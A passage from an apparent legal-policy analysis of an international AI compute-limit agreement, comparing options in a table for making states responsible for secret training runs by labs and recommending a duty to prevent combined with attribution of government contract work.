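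The agreement should also specify that routine safety work, such as licensing a lab, testing its models or placing an inspector in its data centre, does not by itself make the lab's conduct attributable to the state. This exemption should end if the inspector starts giving orders about what to train.

### The options compared

The table applies each option to the secret training run.

| Option | What the complaining state must prove | Best case | Main cost |
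|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement | One of the existing routes to attribution | Quick, with wide support | Adds no new obligation |
| List of reserved work | The ministry outsourced a listed task | The contract itself is the breach | Hard to agree on, and misses private runs |
| Contract work as state conduct | The lab did the run under a government contract | Disobedience by the lab is no defence | Encourages informal arrangements |
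| All national activities | The run was a national activity and exceeded the limit | Covers every lab without proof of a contract | The state may be responsible despite taking care |
| Duty to prevent | The state failed to take the required measures | Familiar, and covers private labs | A diligent state may escape responsibility |

The most promising combination is a duty to prevent, with specific measures, and a rule that attributes government contract work to the state. The duty to prevent would cover commercial labs without requiring governments to guarantee their behaviour. The contract rule would be stricter about runs that a government had paid for, where it has the most influence and the strongest motive to cheat. Making states responsible for all national activities would give other states more protection, but governments are unlikely to accept this for their most valuable companies,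 since they have failed for more than fifteen years to agree on binding rules for private military contractors.

Such an agreement could require each party to prohibit and prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from training above the limit. It could also treat any run that a government orders or specifically pays for as that government's own. The complaining state would still need evidence of the run and its size. To deal with secret contracts, the agreement could let inspectors read them in confidence, or count a run on government-owned chips as government work unless the government proved otherwise.
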